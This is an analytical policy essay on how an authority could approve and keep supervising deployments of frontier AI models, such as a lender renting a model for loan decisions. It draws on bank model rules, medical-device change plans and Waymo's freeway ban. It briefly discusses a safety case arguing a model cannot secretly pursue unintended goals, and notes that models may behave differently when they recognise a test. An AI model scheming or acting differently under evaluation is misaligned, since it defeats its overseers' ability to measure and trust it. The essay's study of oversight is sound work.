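If the lender operated in Illinois, the state would receive information about the lender's supplier but not about its loan process. SR 26-2 wouldn't help, because it excludes generative AI and the lender may not be a bank. Federal law requires lenders to give rejected applicants specific reasons, but if the model misstates what is in a credit file, the lender may unknowingly give false ones.

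From December 2027, a lender in the EU would face the most complete set of rules. Its supplier would have to explain the model's limits, and the lender would have to assess its own system and describe its human oversight. But before the first loan decision, no independent party would have to measure how often the officers and the model together reached the wrong answer, so the difference between the careful and hurried officers in the earlier example could remain unknown. None of the other regimes or proposals requires this measurement either.

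The rules also do little to connect the supplier's evidence to the lender's circumstances. In Illinois, a transparency report must list a model's intended uses, but an auditor doesn't have to check that the developer tested the model on applicants like the lender's. Even in the EU, where the lender would receive technical information about the model, it would have to work out for itself whether the supplier's tests are relevant to self-employed borrowers.

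The 50 lenders renting the same model are a harder case. SR 26-2 advises a bank to consider whether several of its own models share data or assumptions and could fail together, but this advice doesn't cover models at other banks. The EU's reports of serious incidents might reveal a pattern across lenders if each lender noticed its errors and recognised them as serious. No regime requires anyone to collect the refusals from all 50 and look for applicants whom every lender rejected.

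## What a use test for frontier AI would examine

An authority examining the consumer lender's loan process might apply the use test from bank supervision. It would first have to identify what corresponds to the bank's estimates.

A bank's probability of default (PD) has two jobs. Loan officers use it to make decisions, and the bank also gives it to the supervisor as a measure of risk. At the lender, two different things do these jobs. Loan officers use the model's recommendation to approve or decline. The measure of risk is a test result, such as a finding that the model gets 2% of applications wrong. An examiner would therefore need to ask three separate questions:

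1. Is the arrangement in use the same as the one somebody tested?
2. Do the developer and the lender rely on the test results in their own decisions?
3. Does the deployment work safely with its real staff and data?

A firm could do well on two of these and badly on the third. The lender might test the exact system it uses and take the results seriously, but if it tested only 50 easy applications, it would learn very little about whether the deployment was safe.

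### Which questions the bank rule asks

The use test mainly addresses the second question, reliance. The Basel Committee expects supervisors to look at where a bank uses its estimates and to see evidence that people inside the bank have challenged those estimates as a result of using them.

For a developer, the equivalent would be a record showing that test results changed its decisions. OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra after its own tests is good evidence of this, because the company gave up a planned release. The lender might use its measured error rate to decide how many loan officers to employ or which refusals need a second reading. If it told the authority that the model was wrong 2% of the time but planned its staffing around 4%, it would be acting like a bank that keeps one set of PDs for its supervisor and another for its own decisions.

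Officers could follow every one of the model's recommendations even if nobody at the lender had looked at a test result.

The bank rule covers the first question only in part. Supervisors look for missing or outdated ratings, and they can usually identify the model because the bank runs it. With frontier AI, even identifying the model can be difficult. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) describes an attempt by six outside reviewers to assess Google DeepMind's safety case for Gemini 2.5 Pro, an argument that the model was unable to cause severe harm by secretly pursuing goals its developers didn't intend. The reviewers couldn't tell whether "AI model" meant the language model alone or also its tools, long-term memory and guardrails.

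DeepMind had written that the case applied to internal deployment. But the reviewers couldn't find out which teams would use the model, for what purposes, or whether "internal" included all of Google's roughly 185,000 employees. Nobody can compare the arrangement that was tested with the one in use if the document doesn't describe them.

The use test doesn't cover the third question, since a bank can pass it and still make bad loans. An authority that copied only the use test would leave out the question that matters most to the lender's applicants.

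### Where the comparison breaks down

Supervisors can check estimated probabilities of default against actual defaults because borrowers default fairly often. The lender's ordinary mistakes are also common enough to count. Catastrophic failures are too rare to count, and even one would be unacceptable.

Suppose a model goes through 10,000 tests without a catastrophic failure. At the usual 95% confidence level, its true failure rate could still be as high as three in 10,000. Showing that the rate was below one in a million would take about three million failure-free tests. Even then, the tests would have to resemble the situations in which the model might fail.

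Banks have a milder version of this problem with loans that rarely default. The Basel Committee suggests combining similar groups of loans until there are enough defaults to analyse. If an estimate is still too unreliable, the bank can use the top of the estimate's plausible range in the capital formula.

Combining groups would help the lender measure its errors on unusual kinds of application, but it wouldn't help an examiner estimate the risk of a catastrophe that has never happened. Using the top of the range of plausible failure rates would work better. After 10,000 tests without a failure, an examiner would assume a failure rate of three in 10,000 rather than zero. That rate is far too high for a failure that might kill thousands of people, so the case for safety would have to rest on something other than failure counts, such as evidence that the model lacks a dangerous ability or has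 no access to the tools it would need.

The motive to cheat is also harder to measure. A supervisor can calculate how much capital a bank saves by reporting a low PD, but has no formula for what the lender gains by reporting a low error rate. The lender might save on loan officers' salaries, and the developer might get a product to market a few months sooner.

However, the lender would gain mostly from getting its reported error rate below the authority's limit, whereas a bank gains from every small reduction in its reported PDs. The loan officers who kept altering applications that had just missed their bank's cut-off had the same incentive as the lender, so examiners should look hardest at results that only just pass.

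### Renting a model

Most banks with approved models built their own, but some use models or data from outside suppliers. The Basel Committee's guidelines for these "vendor products" are the closest thing in bank supervision to instructions for the lender.

A bank gets no exemption because its supplier keeps the method secret. It has to make up for what it can't see with more checks of other kinds. It might compare the supplier's estimates with those of another model or with what happened to its own loans. To find out whether the supplier built the model from loans like the bank's, it can arrange to inspect a sample of the loans the supplier used.

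The guidelines give the bank four main duties:

- It should explain where it uses the product, why it chose it over building its own, and what alternatives it considered.
- It should understand the product's methods and limits, including the effect of the secret parts, and keep staff with this knowledge for as long as it uses the product.
- It should show that the product suits its own borrowers, and add any important information that the product leaves out.
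- It should check the product's performance at least once a year.

The supplier should share its validation reports and evidence that its data are relevant to the bank's loans. "Perhaps most critically", according to the guidelines, the bank should be able to test the model on its own portfolio. How much of this a bank must do depends on how heavily it relies on the product.

The lender could do most of these things. It could run several thousand old applications through the model it rents and a competing one, then have experienced officers review the cases where the two give different results. It could also ask for a sample of the documents the developer used to test how well the model reads financial records, and check whether any came from people with irregular incomes.

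Some of the guidance works poorly for frontier models. Suppliers are supposed to describe a model's key parameters and how changes in them affect the results. This is reasonable for a credit scorecard with a few factors, but a frontier model has so many parameters that no such description would help the lender. A small lender also has little power to make a large AI company hand over its test records. An authority could collect the evidence once and share it with every lender that rents the model, which is another reason to examine the model as well as the deployments.

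Juneja and Sane (2026), in *Supervising what you cannot inspect*, think that demands for more documentation would lead banks to choose models that are easy to document rather than the ones that suit them best. They propose that supervisors instead examine the deployment's behaviour, including its limits, exceptions and overrides. This makes sense for lending errors, which an examiner can find in the lender's records, but it is less useful for a dangerous ability that no ordinary loan application would reveal.

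### A test of radiologists and AI together

One of the best examples of a deployment-specific evaluation is a randomised trial of 105,934 women in Sweden's breast cancer screening programme, reported in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026). Two radiologists normally read each mammogram. In the AI group, a specialist system first sorted the mammograms by risk. One radiologist then read each low-risk mammogram and two read each high-risk one, with the system highlighting suspicious areas.

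The main outcome was the number of *interval cancers*, which screening misses and doctors diagnose before the next round or within two years. The programme records these women as healthy on the day of screening, so the researchers could find these cancers only by following everyone up.

| | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Women in the analysis | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
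| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Share of cancers found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of women without cancer correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Under the protocol, AI-supported screening would pass if the rate of interval cancers was no more than 20% higher than without AI. The observed rate was 12% lower, with a 95% confidence interval from 35% lower to 18% higher, so AI-supported screening passed narrowly.

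ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026) reports the 12% as a reduction caused by AI. The trial doesn't establish that, because chance could easily explain a difference of 11 cancers. What it does show is that the programme could use AI without letting many more cancers through. Since interim results had found a 44% cut in the radiologists' reading work, that is a valuable finding.

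The trial's evidence applies to a particular arrangement, however. ecancer notes that the trial covered one country, one type of mammography device and one AI system, and that the radiologists were moderately to highly experienced. The researchers didn't collect information on race or ethnicity. A clinic with junior radiologists would need its own evidence.

The trial also took nearly five years, from enrolling its first women in April 2021 to publishing its full results in January 2026. A frontier developer would have replaced its model many times in that period.

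A quicker test on old images can mislead because people behave differently when they expect to find something. In *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence*, radiologists read 758 mammograms, half of which showed cancer. Doctors had already read the same images in ordinary screening, where cancer is rare.

| | Cancers found | Healthy women correctly cleared |
|---|---|---|
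| Ordinary screening | 61% | 98% |
| Experiment without AI | 81% | 67% |
| Experiment with AI | 75% | 86% |

The radiologists in the experiment found many more cancers but also raised many more false alarms. AI support appeared to make them miss cancers, whereas in the Swedish trial the AI group found more. The two studies differ in other ways, so their results don't contradict each other. But the lender should still design its own test with care, because loan officers given applications where half the recommendations were wrong would probably be far more alert than in their ordinary work.

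### Novices in a biology laboratory

Researchers can also imitate a use that nobody would submit for approval. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI helps beginners with the kind of laboratory work involved in making a virus. They recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience and gave them eight weeks to attempt five tasks. They randomly chose 77 of them to have access to the leading models of mid-2025, without the classifiers that normally block dangerous requests. The other 76 could use only the rest of the internet. The staff who assessed the results didn't know which group each person was in.

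The main measure was how many people completed all three core tasks. Four of the 77 with AI did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%).

AI seemed to help a little. The AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. Pooling the tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.7 to 2.6. The models often gave people incorrect DNA sequences, and both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource.

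A test of the models alone would have suggested a bigger effect, since they did very well on biology benchmarks. A test of people working at computers would have too. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, 2026) reports that novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate on computer-based biology problems as novices with only the internet. An authority could therefore reach opposite conclusions depending on whether it tested people at computers or in a laboratory.

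The laboratory trial is still weak evidence that the models were safe. Hong and colleagues had expected about 19% of the internet group and 40% of the AI group to finish the core tasks, but so few did that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. It also left out some obstacles a real attacker would face, such as obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory.

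Hong and colleagues warn against treating the result as a worst-case estimate. Models have improved greatly since the summer of 2025, and one that no longer gave people incorrect sequences might help them much more. An authority could reuse the trial's design, but it shouldn't rely on the result for newer models.

### Two proposals for approving deployments

*AI Deployment Authorisation* proposes scoring each deployment, which it defines by its model, data, possible actions, human role, shutdown controls and intended use. Assessors would score the deployment from 0 to 100 on risk, alignment (how well it follows human goals and rules), externality (its effects on third parties), control and auditability. It would have to reach a minimum on each of the five, so an accurate system that nobody could switch off would fail. In safety-critical uses, the low end of each score's margin of error would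 also have to meet the minimum.

The proposal relies heavily on insurers, who could refuse to cover deployments that lack a certificate. This is promising because an insurer, like a bank under the use test, loses money if the assessment is wrong.

But there is no evidence that the scoring works. The paper contains no trial or worked example, and it doesn't explain how an assessor would turn a lender's records into, say, an externality score of 70. The direction of the scale is also confusing, because the paper defines the risk score as the probability and severity of harm, yet a deployment must score high enough to be approved. Scoring one real deployment would have exposed this inconsistency. Presumably a high score is supposed to mean low risk.

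*Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues, 2026) proposes a more practical scheme. Hsu is a former acting head of the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, one of the main American bank regulators. A profile would make a claim about one deployed AI agent, covering how independently it works, its setting, which actions it may and may not take, and its safeguards.

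Each part of the claim can fail a test. For example, a firm's claim that its agent can only read customer records is false if the agent's login also lets it change them. A firm could start by compiling a profile from its own documents, then test the agent, and finally have an independent assessor run the tests. Each of the four parts gets a grade for the strength of its evidence, and the whole profile gets the lowest of those grades. Failing a critical safety condition would block the profile, however well the agent did on average.

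The scheme's treatment of human review is the most useful part for the lender. A policy requiring officers to approve every decision isn't enough. Hsu and colleagues would look at how long reviewers take, how often they edit or reject a proposal, and whether they notice wrong proposals planted by testers. If reviewers approve almost everything by reflex, the profile must class the agent as more independent than it is under the firm's policy. These checks would probably show that the lender's hurried officers approve by reflex.

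The scheme is still a working draft, and the proposed next step is to try it on real deployments. It doesn't yet establish which patterns in an approval log show careful review. A fast approval might come from a bored officer or from an expert looking at an easy case. The profile also leaves fairness to other rules, so a lender with an excellent profile could still discriminate.

A third framework has at least had a first trial. In *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026) applied theirs to a document-tagging tool at a large company and a public agency's tool for allocating housing assistance. They also interviewed six experts. They found early signs that the framework was usable and could find problems specific to each system. That is encouraging, but none of the three proposals yet has evidence that deployments which pass go on to do less harm.

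### The lender's evidence file

Without waiting for one of these schemes, an authority could let the lender begin with a supervised pilot, in which experienced officers recheck decisions before they reach applicants. It could then grant full approval if the lender produced the following evidence. The numbers are illustrative, and a real authority would set them according to how much harm a wrong decision does.

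| Evidence | Pass condition |
|---|---|
| Record of the model version, instructions, tool, filter and staffing behind each decision | All of 300 randomly chosen decisions used the arrangement that the lender tested |
| Developer's test results and list of known faults | The tests cover documents and applicants like the lender's, or the lender has filled the gaps with its own tests |
| Model's recommendations on 1,000 past applications from each main group of applicants | No more than 3% are wrong in any group |
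| Pairs of applications that differ only in signs of, for example, ethnicity or religion | Both applications in a pair get the same decision, apart from differences that also appear between identical copies |
| Recheck of 2,000 final decisions by experienced officers who can't see the model's recommendation | The error rate is below 1.5%, even at the top of its 95% range |
| 200 wrong recommendations hidden in a year's ordinary work | Officers catch at least half |
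| Log of every override and repeated attempt | Overrides make decisions more accurate, and officers don't resubmit refused applications without new information |
| 100 complete case files, chosen by the examiner | Every reason for a decision matches a document in the file |
| Follow-up of refused applicants | Those who get a loan anyway default clearly more often than those the lender accepted |
| Minutes, budgets and staffing plans | Managers use the same error rates that they gave the authority, and acted on every failed test |
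| A day's work without the model | Staff keep within the usual error limit |

In the earlier example, the model was wrong about 1% of salaried applicants and 6% of self-employed ones. Its overall error rate of 2% would meet a single 3% limit, but if the lender applied that limit to each group separately, the model would fail for self-employed applicants. The authority could then approve the model for salaried applicants and have officers assess self-employed applicants without it.

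The recheck of 2,000 decisions would separate the careful officers from the hurried ones. Careful officers would leave about 16 errors, or 0.8%, with the top of the 95% range at about 1.3%. Hurried officers would leave about 32, or 1.6%, and fail. Officers who caught most of the model's errors but overturned too many of its correct recommendations would also fail.

The lender needs to plant hidden errors sparingly. Adding 200 to a year's 10,000 applications would double the share of wrong recommendations from 2% to about 4%, and adding many more might make the officers more alert than usual. The lender must also intercept each planted recommendation before it affects an applicant. Because models may behave differently when they recognise a test, the lender still needs to recheck live decisions even if the model does well on old applications.

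### How the banks' failures could recur

The lender could still cheat with a file like this. German banks reported probabilities of default that were too low when their capital requirements depended on them. The lender could similarly choose easy applications for its tests, or count a refusal as correct whenever the applicant's file contained any possible reason for it. The examiner should therefore pick the sample and agree on what counts as an error before the lender sees the results.

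Loan officers whose pay depends on lending might reword an applicant's job description until the model recommended approval. This should show up in the log of repeated attempts, as it did at the bank where officers altered their entries.

Northern Rock's staff hid bad loans by counting them as neither arrears nor repossessions. The lender's staff could hide wrong refusals by recording them as withdrawn by the customer. To detect this, an examiner can check that every application has an outcome and phone some of the people who supposedly withdrew.

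Northern Rock's permission also didn't cover its dependence on other institutions for funding. The lender depends on its AI supplier in a similar way. If the supplier withdrew the model or had a long outage, a low error rate wouldn't help the lender. The file therefore includes a day without the model.

At HBOS, specialists spent years reviewing models and generally didn't read individual loan files. An examiner with this much test data to check could easily make the same mistake. The test includes the 100 case files partly to make someone read what applicants submitted and compare it with the reasons they received. If the lender can't show that its managers use the error rates, the examiner should also find out what they do use, which may be the cost per application.

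Wrongful refusals are still the hardest errors to find. Juneja and Sane suggest checking credit records to see whether rejected applicants got a loan elsewhere and how they fared. This is cheap and would often work, but it fails when 50 lenders rent the same model and all refuse the same people, because there are no loans to look up. A lender could instead test its refusals by making small loans to a random selection of borderline applicants it would otherwise refuse. It would have to accept losses from those who didn't repay, and it should leave out anyone the debt would clearly harm.

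## Keeping an approval valid when the model or its use changes

The lender's evidence file describes the deployment as it was set up during one period. A month after the authority approves the deployment, the developer may replace the model. The lender's engineers may rewrite the instructions or connect another tool. Managers may start using the recommendations to set interest rates, a purpose for which nobody tested them.

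An approval can also go out of date without any decision by the lender. Suppose the model makes 80 errors a year among 8,000 salaried applicants, and careful loan officers catch 60% of them, leaving 32. A new version makes only 68 errors. Because the officers see fewer mistakes, they trust the model more and catch only half, leaving 34, so the lender's decisions become slightly worse even though the model has improved.

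Hsu and colleagues describe a similar problem with AI agents at banks. An agent's risk changes with its model, tools, login permissions and surroundings, so it can move outside its approved limits without any explicit decision by the bank.

### One update and all its customers

Suppose the authority has approved the lender's system for salaried applicants only, and the developer then releases an update. The update lowers the model's error rate from 0.8% to 0.4% for applicants with one job but raises it from 2.4% to 4% for applicants with several. The table compares this lender with a second lender that has more applicants with several jobs.

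| Salaried applicants | Model's errors before the update | Model's errors after it |
|---|---|---|
| First lender: 7,000 with one job, 1,000 with several | 80 | 68 |
| Second lender: 4,000 with one job, 4,000 with several | 128 | 176 |

The update improves the first lender's total, but the model would now fail a 3% limit for applicants with several jobs. The same update gives the second lender 48 more errors a year. If 50 lenders rent the model, they may all receive the update on the same day, along with hospitals and software companies that use it for other work.

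The developer knows what it changed but can't see which loan decisions were wrong, and the lenders, who can each examine their own decisions, may not know that the model has changed. Meghji, a former innovation chief at the US deposit insurer who now runs an AI company, tells banks in *The Fed Just Told You the Price of the Light Touch* to ask what happens when a supplier installs an update they didn't request or test.

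Many developers let business customers keep using their current version for a while, which would give the lender time to test the update. But developers eventually retire old versions, so the lender can only postpone the change.

### Bank models: approval or notice

EU banks need permission for material changes to the models they use to set capital, although the ECB had found some banks with no policy on model changes at all. In March 2026 the European Banking Authority (EBA), which drafts detailed banking rules for the EU, proposed to reduce the number of changes that need permission. The EBA's *Draft Regulatory Technical Standards On amending Delegated Regulation (EU) No 529/2014* (2026) sorts changes into three groups:

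| What the bank must do | Examples |
|---|---|
| Get approval first | Replacing a simple formula with a neural network; any change that cuts the risk-weighted assets (RWA) covered by the rating system by at least 15%, or the whole bank's credit-risk RWA by at least 1.5% |
| Tell the supervisor at least two months ahead | A cut of at least 5% in the RWA covered by the rating system; new rules on overrides; dropping a validation test; using the rating system for fewer purposes |
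| Tell the supervisor afterwards | Most other changes |

The percentages count only reductions in RWA, which benefit the bank. A bank can't avoid approval by splitting a change into smaller ones. Two successive cuts of 8% would each need only notice, but together they reduce RWA by 15.4%, so the bank needs approval. A bank that is unsure which group a change belongs to must choose the strictest one that might apply. A similar rule for AI would help close the gap that Kwon and Casper identified in the reporting of daily changes to internal models.

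The draft also covers some changes in use. A bank that wants to rate a new kind of loan with an existing model needs approval if it can't prove that the model's data represent those loans, or if their RWA would be at least 15% of the RWA the model already covers. But new loans of a kind the model already rates don't count as a change, so if the bank's ordinary borrowers gradually became different from those in the model's data, these rules would not require a new approval. The supervisor would have to rely on validation to reveal the problem.

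The EBA wants to require fewer approvals because banks' requests have overloaded supervisors, leaving them less time to investigate problems on their own initiative. Waiting for approval has also delayed repairs to faulty models, so a strict approval rule can keep a bad model in use for longer.

The EBA considered relying on percentages alone to decide which changes need approval. That would have exempted about 70% of the changes that had needed it, which the EBA thought was too many. Changing how a model ranks borrowers may have little effect on capital until economic conditions change, so the EBA kept the approval requirement for fundamental redesigns, whatever their immediate effect. The EBA has submitted the revised rules to the European Commission and lists them as not yet applicable.

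An AI authority would need a different measure, because a frontier model has no single output comparable to RWA. For the lender, the authority could use the error rate in each group on a fixed set of past applications. That wouldn't measure the effect of using the model for a new purpose, such as setting interest rates, so a new purpose should always need approval.

### Medical devices: changes agreed in advance

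In the United States, most moderate-risk medical devices need *clearance* from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). The manufacturer must show that its device is substantially equivalent to one already legally marketed for the same intended use. For example, a company with clearance for software that alerts a specialist to a suspected stroke on a brain scan would need a new clearance to market it as a way to rule out strokes.

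The manufacturer also needs a new clearance for any change that could significantly affect the device's safety or effectiveness. This is awkward for AI software, which a company may want to retrain whenever it gets more data. In December 2022 Congress gave the FDA the power to approve a *predetermined change control plan* along with the device. In the plan, the manufacturer describes the changes it expects to make, explains how it will develop and test them, and assesses their risks and benefits. It can then release an update without applying again if the update follows the plan and passes the tests. Other significant changes still need a new application.

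The lender could agree on a similar plan with its authority. The plan might allow it to reword its instructions or adopt an update once it had repeated the evidence file's test on past applications and stayed within the 3% limit for every group. At the second lender in the example, the update would fail for applicants with several jobs. That lender could stay on the old version or have its officers assess those applicants without the model.

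This works best when the company that writes the plan also controls the changes. The lender doesn't control its supplier's updates, and even the developer may not know what a new model can do until after training and testing. A plan could specify the tests in advance, but nobody could be sure they would cover an unexpected ability.

Medical-device rules also do little to control how people use a cleared device. The FDA generally doesn't regulate the practice of medicine, so a doctor may use the device for a purpose that the manufacturer can't advertise. A manufacturer's plan for retraining its software also wouldn't reveal that radiologists had begun to accept the software's alerts by reflex.

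### Waymo: withdrawing part of an approval

Waymo, a driverless taxi company owned by Alphabet, carries passengers in California under a permit from the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV). On 5 November 2026, three of its cars entered an active construction closure on a freeway near Burlingame. The next day, another Waymo car tried to pass highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic, according to Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*.

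The DMV changed the permit on 11 November to bar Waymo's driverless cars from freeways, calling their operation there an "imminent hazard to public safety". City service continued, and Sataua (2026) reports in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* that Waymo provides more than half a million rides a week on surface streets. The company also paused driverless freeway rides in Phoenix, Miami and Austin, where the DMV has no authority.

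A regulator can narrow an approval more easily if the approval already names the conditions it covers. The California DMV's proposed permit rules would require a manufacturer to identify the conditions in which its cars are designed to drive themselves, and to certify that the cars can't drive themselves in any others. The lender's approval could list the kinds of applicant and decision it covers. A regulator could then suspend the model's use for applicants with several jobs without stopping the rest of the lender's business.

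Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by June 2026. Waymo calculates that they had 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had over the same distance, and 95% fewer crashes that caused serious injury or death.

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by insurers, studied about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports 68% fewer crashes that people would typically report to the police and 81% fewer injury crashes. The injury figure is almost the same as Waymo's own, so there is little reason to think the company is exaggerating.

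Neither result is good evidence about freeways. Waymo compares its cars with people driving on surface streets, and the IIHS data end before the company began offering freeway trips to passengers in California in November 2025. Waymo says the incident near Burlingame involved no collisions or injuries, so it wouldn't appear in a count of crashes. Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, told Sataua that Waymo's software keeps changing, so it is hard to draw firm conclusions from miles driven by earlier versions.

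The DMV had already restricted Waymo after similar incidents in May. Waymo took corrective action and gradually brought freeway rides back from late July. According to KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*, the new restriction will last until Waymo shows the DMV that its corrective action has worked. If an authority suspended the lender's approval, the lender should likewise have to show that its repair worked, not just describe it, before the approval is restored.

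### Three designs for AI

The simplest design is a fixed term, after which the lender must apply again. Updates cause no delay, and the authority can predict its costs. The authority can also protect its assessors' independence fairly easily by sending a different assessor each time. But if the developer releases a new version every two months, a two-year approval will outlast the tested version by 22 months. A three-month term would reduce this gap but require eight times as many reviews.

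Under a second design, certain changes end the approval. Hsu and colleagues would list which changes void a finding, which need a partial retest and which have no effect. They would also set an expiry date, so the finding would end on that date or when a voiding change occurs, whichever comes first. For the lender, a new purpose or the removal of the loan officers should void the approval. A model update should require a retest, and correcting a spelling mistake in a help page should have no effect.

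The amount of review work depends on how often the model or its use changes. If 50 lenders each had to retest after six updates a year, the authority would have 300 retests to review annually. It could instead test each update once for all the lenders and have each lender run a shorter check on its own applicants.

Delay is a more serious problem. If every update voided the approvals immediately, all 50 lenders might have to stop using the model at once. If they had to wait weeks for permission to install an update, they might go without an urgent security repair. The rules should therefore let a lender return to the old version or rely on its officers' own judgement. A lender should also be able to install an urgent repair immediately if experienced officers recheck the decisions.

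This design also depends on the lender noticing a change and classifying it honestly. The EU's draft rules for banks require an independent internal review of the classification and give the supervisor two months to challenge a change announced in advance. But they let each bank define how much its ranking of borrowers must change before the change counts as fundamental. A lender with the same freedom might set the limit just above the effect of the next change it wanted to make.

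The third design is *continuous supervision* by a team of officials assigned to one company. The team receives data regularly, talks to staff, demands documents when something looks odd and sometimes investigates a subject in depth. In 2014 the US Federal Reserve had a team of 15 to 20 people for each of the eight largest bank holding companies. Teams of 20 for six frontier developers would take 120 people. Assigning even one official to each of the 120,000 deployments in the earlier example would take 1,000 times as many.

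A dedicated team could examine an update before its release and follow internal models that change every day. It could also notice changes that nobody had thought to list, such as a developer giving a model much wider access to its servers. But officials who work with the same people for years may adopt their outlook, or hope for a better-paid job at the company. An authority could rotate its staff, make them wait before joining a company they had supervised, and leave the final decision on an approval to someone outside the team. However, each official who rotates out takes knowledge of the company with them. A dedicated team can also overlook a serious danger, as the one at HBOS did.

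| | Fixed term | Lapses on defined changes | Continuous supervision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost | Predictable | Rises with every update | High for each company |
| Delay | Only at renewal | Possible at every update | Short if the team sees updates early |
| Changes it misses | Most of those between reviews | Those not listed or not reported | Those outside the team's attention |
| Independence from the firm | Easiest to protect | Weakened if the firm classifies its own changes | Hardest to protect |

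Continuous supervision suits developers because there are few of them and their models change quickly. For the lender, it makes more sense to have an approval that lapses when defined changes occur, and that also has an expiry date to account for gradual changes, such as the officers' growing trust in the model.

The authority would also need to connect its findings about the developer with its approvals of the lenders. Hsu and colleagues propose such a link for banks that build many agents on one shared platform. A fault in the platform could affect every agent at once without appearing in any agent's profile, so the platform would have its own profile. If the platform's profile became void, so would the profiles of all the agents built on it. The authority could likewise tie each lender's approval to the finding about the model version it uses. If the developer's supervisors discovered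 a serious flaw, they could suspend that version at all 50 lenders without waiting for each lender's examiner to find it.

### Who holds the records

Waymo both develops the software and runs the taxis, so the DMV can ask it for both kinds of record, whereas the lender and its supplier each hold only one kind. Meghji raises this problem for a bank whose software supplier builds on another company's model. If an agent fails to flag a suspicious transaction, it isn't clear which of the three companies' documentation the bank should show its examiner.

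| Design | Records from the lender | Records from the developer |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed term | Decisions, overrides and errors from the whole term, with the model version behind each decision | Dates and descriptions of all updates during the term |
| Lapses on defined changes | Dated log of changes to instructions, tools, staffing and purpose, with retest results; prompt reports of serious errors | Notice before each update, with test results and known faults; prompt warnings about faults found later |
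| Continuous supervision of the developer | Regular error totals and reports of serious incidents | Internal test results, logs of internal use, incident reports, and access to staff and unreleased models |

Each decision needs a version label that the developer supplies and the lender can't alter. If 50 lenders each reported three strange refusals, the authority could see that all 150 came from the same update. Most of these errors would fall outside current incident-reporting laws, which mainly cover much more serious harm. The lenders could send the authority a short description and keep the files, so that the developer didn't receive the applicants' personal data.

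Incident reports are of limited use without a count of how often people used the system. The federal government requires driverless-car companies to report crashes but not the miles they drive. Waymo publishes its mileage voluntarily and other companies don't, so the IIHS could calculate a crash rate only for Waymo. Its researchers also had to remove hundreds of redundant records and judge from written descriptions which crashes a person would have reported. *Rise of the machines*, the study behind the IIHS figures, says this method can't be sustained as the number of incidents grows. Lenders should therefore report their total number of applications along with their errors, and all use the same definition of an error.

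Before it approves the deployment, the authority should settle which records the lender and the developer will each keep, because the lender may later change suppliers or the developer may retire the model. Some borrowers default years after the lender approves them, so both companies would have to keep their records long after that version of the model had gone out of use.
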